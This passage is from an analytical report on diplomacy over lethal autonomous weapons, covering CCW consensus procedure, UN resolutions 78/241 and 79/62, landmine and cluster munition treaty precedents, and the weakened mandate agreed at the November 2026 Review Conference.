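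In its reply to the Belén Communiqué, the State Department also argued that it was too early to negotiate. It said governments still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, so negotiations would probably fail. It proposed clarifying existing law first. Guillermet made a similar point in Luxembourg but drew the opposite conclusion. The objection has weakened since then, because the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a working description of these weapons. The expert group has provisionally agreed on that description, though its members have reserved the right to reopen everything.

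Existing law still leaves gaps. The United States and Britain argued that explainability and traceability have no basis in humanitarian law. If they are right, existing law does not require either, and anyone who thinks them necessary needs a new rule. In May 2023 the expert group agreed that states must not use weapons "incapable of being used in compliance" with humanitarian law. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) objected that this "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) pointed out that if general principles were always enough, states would not have needed the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons.

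Military practice is also changing. The ICRC (2026) reports that armies already use autonomous weapons, generally against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and often under supervision, but warns that they are loosening these constraints. Lawyers interpret general principles partly by looking at what armies do, so a decade of looser practice could change what "feasible precautions" means even if the wording stays the same.

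### Can anyone check?

Verification is the harder problem because inspectors cannot see software updates the way they can see and count missiles. The worst precedent is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which left the states that complied at a disadvantage they didn't know about.

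The landmine treaty is a limited guide to verifying a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members can ask for fact-finding missions, and campaigners publish a yearly report on compliance, but mines also leave evidence in the ground and in hospitals, whereas a crater doesn't show whether a person approved the strike. Registers and tamper-resistant logs would help after an incident if the state concerned agreed to open them. Some breaches would be easier to detect than others. A manufacturer that advertises a weapon for hunting people without an operator comes close to admitting a breach, while a commander who ignores a limit on patrol time may never be caught. These difficulties favour rules whose breaches leave evidence, but they don't favour a declaration over a treaty, because a declaration is no easier to verify.

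### The record of landmines and cluster munitions

The remaining objection is that the main military powers would stay out, so a treaty would bind only states that would have avoided these weapons anyway. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the mine ban nor the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, replies that concerned governments, not the weapons' main producers, achieved most disarmament, and that the resulting law affected how states behaved.

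That is partly right. Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, which they had presumably acquired to use. Britain fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, then joined the convention banning them and destroyed its stocks. Even outsiders felt some pressure. In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making a cluster bomb after political opposition had hurt its sales. The bomb's submunitions used infrared sensors to find vehicles, which made it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

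The pressure failed once a large war began. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban. Chan-Valverde told the First Committee in October 2025, without naming anyone, that such departures erode "the credibility of international humanitarian law".

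All five countries border Russia, which never joined, and their governments did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was using. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. The departures show that a treaty that has lasted through many changes of government can still lose members when the threat changes. Leaving was also difficult. The five governments had to win parliamentary votes, defend the decision in public and wait six months, and the mine ban does not let a state withdraw in the middle of a war. Washington faced none of those obstacles when it reversed its policy in 2020.

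A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under more strain than the mine ban has, because armies expect to depend on these weapons. It therefore matters which states might join. Four of the seven sponsors of WP.4 (Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain) belong to both the mine ban and the cluster munitions convention, although the United States, their closest ally, belongs to neither. Because these four have accepted such treaties before, Costa Rica has a better chance of persuading them than of persuading Russia or the United States.

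A treaty's design also affects whether countries stay in it. The mine ban covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. A two-tier treaty could draw a similar line and let a country on Russia's border keep autonomous missile defences and anti-tank weapons. That country would have less reason to leave than it had with the mine ban. But it would still have to give up autonomous weapons that target soldiers, which a small army facing a large one may want most.

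## Where should the treaty be negotiated, and how far has the effort got?

Costa Rica and its co-sponsors submitted their draft protocol to the CCW, which could adopt it only if no member objected. Some of the states the protocol was meant to restrain have objected to much less demanding proposals.

### Consensus in practice

At CCW meetings, the chair reads out a proposal, asks whether the meeting agrees, and declares the matter decided if nobody objects. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, shows the chair working through the agenda this way. If a delegation objects, the item stays undecided until someone finds wording that delegation will accept. The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can hold up a meeting before discussion of weapons begins.

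At the annual meeting in November 2023, the chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, asked states to confirm the rules of procedure. Russia objected to the role of observers, which include UN agencies, the ICRC and campaign groups, and wanted them to speak only in informal sessions. Twenty-two delegations, including Costa Rica and the United States, defended the existing practice. Russia refused several compromises from Villegas, so after a full day of argument the delegations met informally for all three days. Varella and Acheson report that delegations discussed the main decision, a new mandate for the expert group, only behind closed doors.

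That mandate required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so governments could accept the phrase whether or not they wanted a treaty.

Russia raised the same objection in November 2024, and states again met informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted the rules only on the understanding that non-governmental groups would make no accusations against states. Panama complained there that some states were using consensus as a veto.

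The best argument for consensus is that rules the military powers have accepted are more likely to affect how wars are fought. Japan made roughly this argument in September, when it called for universal and effective rules. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that later join it, so Russia or the United States could let the others adopt one and stay out. When either blocks a protocol, it also stops other governments from making rules for themselves under the convention.

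### The choice of forum

The alternatives to the CCW are the General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority vote, and a stand-alone conference of willing states. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, after talks there had produced too little. The military powers may stay away from such a process, which would then lack their expertise and their influence over their allies.

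The Arms Trade Treaty, which Costa Rica helped to draft, took a middle course. Governments negotiated it under a consensus rule, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. A state's vote did not always predict whether it would join. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020, while the United States voted for the treaty and never ratified it.

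Costa Rica has kept both routes open. The joint statement it read out for a group of states in November 2023 called a CCW protocol one way to achieve a binding treaty, in Varella and Acheson's paraphrase. This let the group keep working in Geneva without committing to wait for a result there. By then, Costa Rica had sponsored both a draft protocol in the CCW and a resolution in New York. Guillermet did not choose between the forums in any of his recorded remarks.

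### Resolution 78/241

Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André, told the General Assembly in September 2023 that Costa Rica would present the resolution with Austria and Mexico, in line with what states had agreed in the Belén Communiqué (André, 2023, *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*). Guillermet had left the ministry by then, and nothing on record connects him with the resolution's text.

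Twenty-seven states submitted the draft, A/C.1/78/L.56, in October, and 16 more added their names later, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The first 27 included Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Kiribati, which takes part in the CCW only as an observer. Only 11 of the 33 states that had endorsed the Belén Communiqué sponsored the draft, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not. A government can support a resolution without sponsoring it, but the region seems to have been less united than the communiqué made it look.

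Before the vote, Acheson (2023) explained in *Breaking the Mythical Chains of Inevitability* that the resolution would ask the Secretary-General to collect views on the legal, ethical, humanitarian and security risks of autonomous weapons and write a report. He was to consult international organisations, academics, industry and civil society as well as governments. The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the problem, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva, but it did not open negotiations or call for a treaty.

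In the First Committee, 164 states voted for the draft and eight abstained. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Niger did not vote against it this time. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. The states were voting for a report, and several of those in favour opposed a treaty, so the figures don't measure support for one, although supporters of a treaty sometimes cite them that way.

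### From a report to a negotiating text

The Secretary-General published the report in 2024 and again called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. That December the Assembly passed a second resolution, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. It provided for two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member.

The informal consultations took place in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and another on regional conferences such as the one in Belén. Maritza Chan spoke at the opening as chair of the First Committee, so she represented the committee, not Costa Rica. Ambassador in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the expert group, welcomed those who were "new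 to the process" (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

The Assembly's third resolution, in late 2025, urged the CCW's members to finish their text with a view to future negotiations. It passed easily, but the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, joined Russia in voting against it.

In Geneva, meanwhile, a large group of governments had decided that the expert group's text was good enough to negotiate on. Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. The parties included Costa Rica, France, Germany and Pakistan. None of the seven sponsors of the rival American-backed draft articles signed it. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the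 convention's 128 parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach a decision by consensus.

The expert group agreed its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The report describes the weapons, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called the result monumental. At a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the remaining issues. Russia, however, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States called the CCW "the best and most credible forum" but did not commit itself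 to negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. Russia held up the proceedings that day by objecting to the agenda.

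Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Costa Rica, which Guillermet no longer represented in Geneva, was not among the proposing states, though three of its Latin American partners were.

By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaigners' count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, for its part, proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate as it weakened over the last days:

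| When | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Nothing settled |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law | A treaty that mostly restated existing law |
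| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A text that bound states only in part |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiations on a text that might bind nobody |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work on a text with no agreed content or legal status |

States adopted the last version and gave themselves until 2028.

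The change of verb angered campaigners most, but a mandate to "elaborate" a text can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. That mandate, however, specified the kind of text to be produced. The more serious loss in Geneva was the word "protocol", which was removed before Russia made its last objections.

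Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the terms "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The talks were closed, so this account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Other reports support the broad outline. The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo, quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), also named the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The two countries probably wanted somewhat different things, since Washington was willing to discuss non-binding guidelines, while Moscow seems to have resisted negotiating at all.

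### Stay in Geneva or leave?

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. These assessments have some merit. The experts' mandate now covers the instrument itself, rather than elements of one as in 2023. They have an agreed text to start from, and the military powers are still taking part. The new wording also does not rule out a binding protocol.

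But nothing in it requires one, and any outcome needs consensus, so Russia and the United States can repeat in 2028 what they did in 2026. The ICRC regretted the decision and renewed its appeal for a binding treaty. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) said "we must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold reached the same conclusion.

The evidence from that week favors the critics' forecast. The number of states that wanted a binding instrument was equal to about three-quarters of the CCW's membership. They made repeated concessions through Friday night and still couldn't get the word "negotiate" accepted. They seem to have nothing new to offer in 2028, so a different result probably depends on Russia or the United States changing its policy.

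A treaty negotiated elsewhere might not attract the states it needs. Britain and Japan, two of the American allies most likely to join one, insisted in September that the work belongs in the CCW. France, which signed the joint statement of 2025, also spoke of regulating the weapons within the convention. These governments can now point to a mandate that runs until 2028 and ask everyone to wait until then. Costa Rica's partners could start a second process without leaving the first, as the phrase "one way" implied, but they would have to persuade hesitant governments that it didn't duplicate the first.

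The First Committee usually finishes its work in early November, so the outcome in Geneva came too late for its 2026 session. Unless the full Assembly takes up the matter sooner, the committee's next regular chance to vote on a negotiating mandate will be in autumn 2027.
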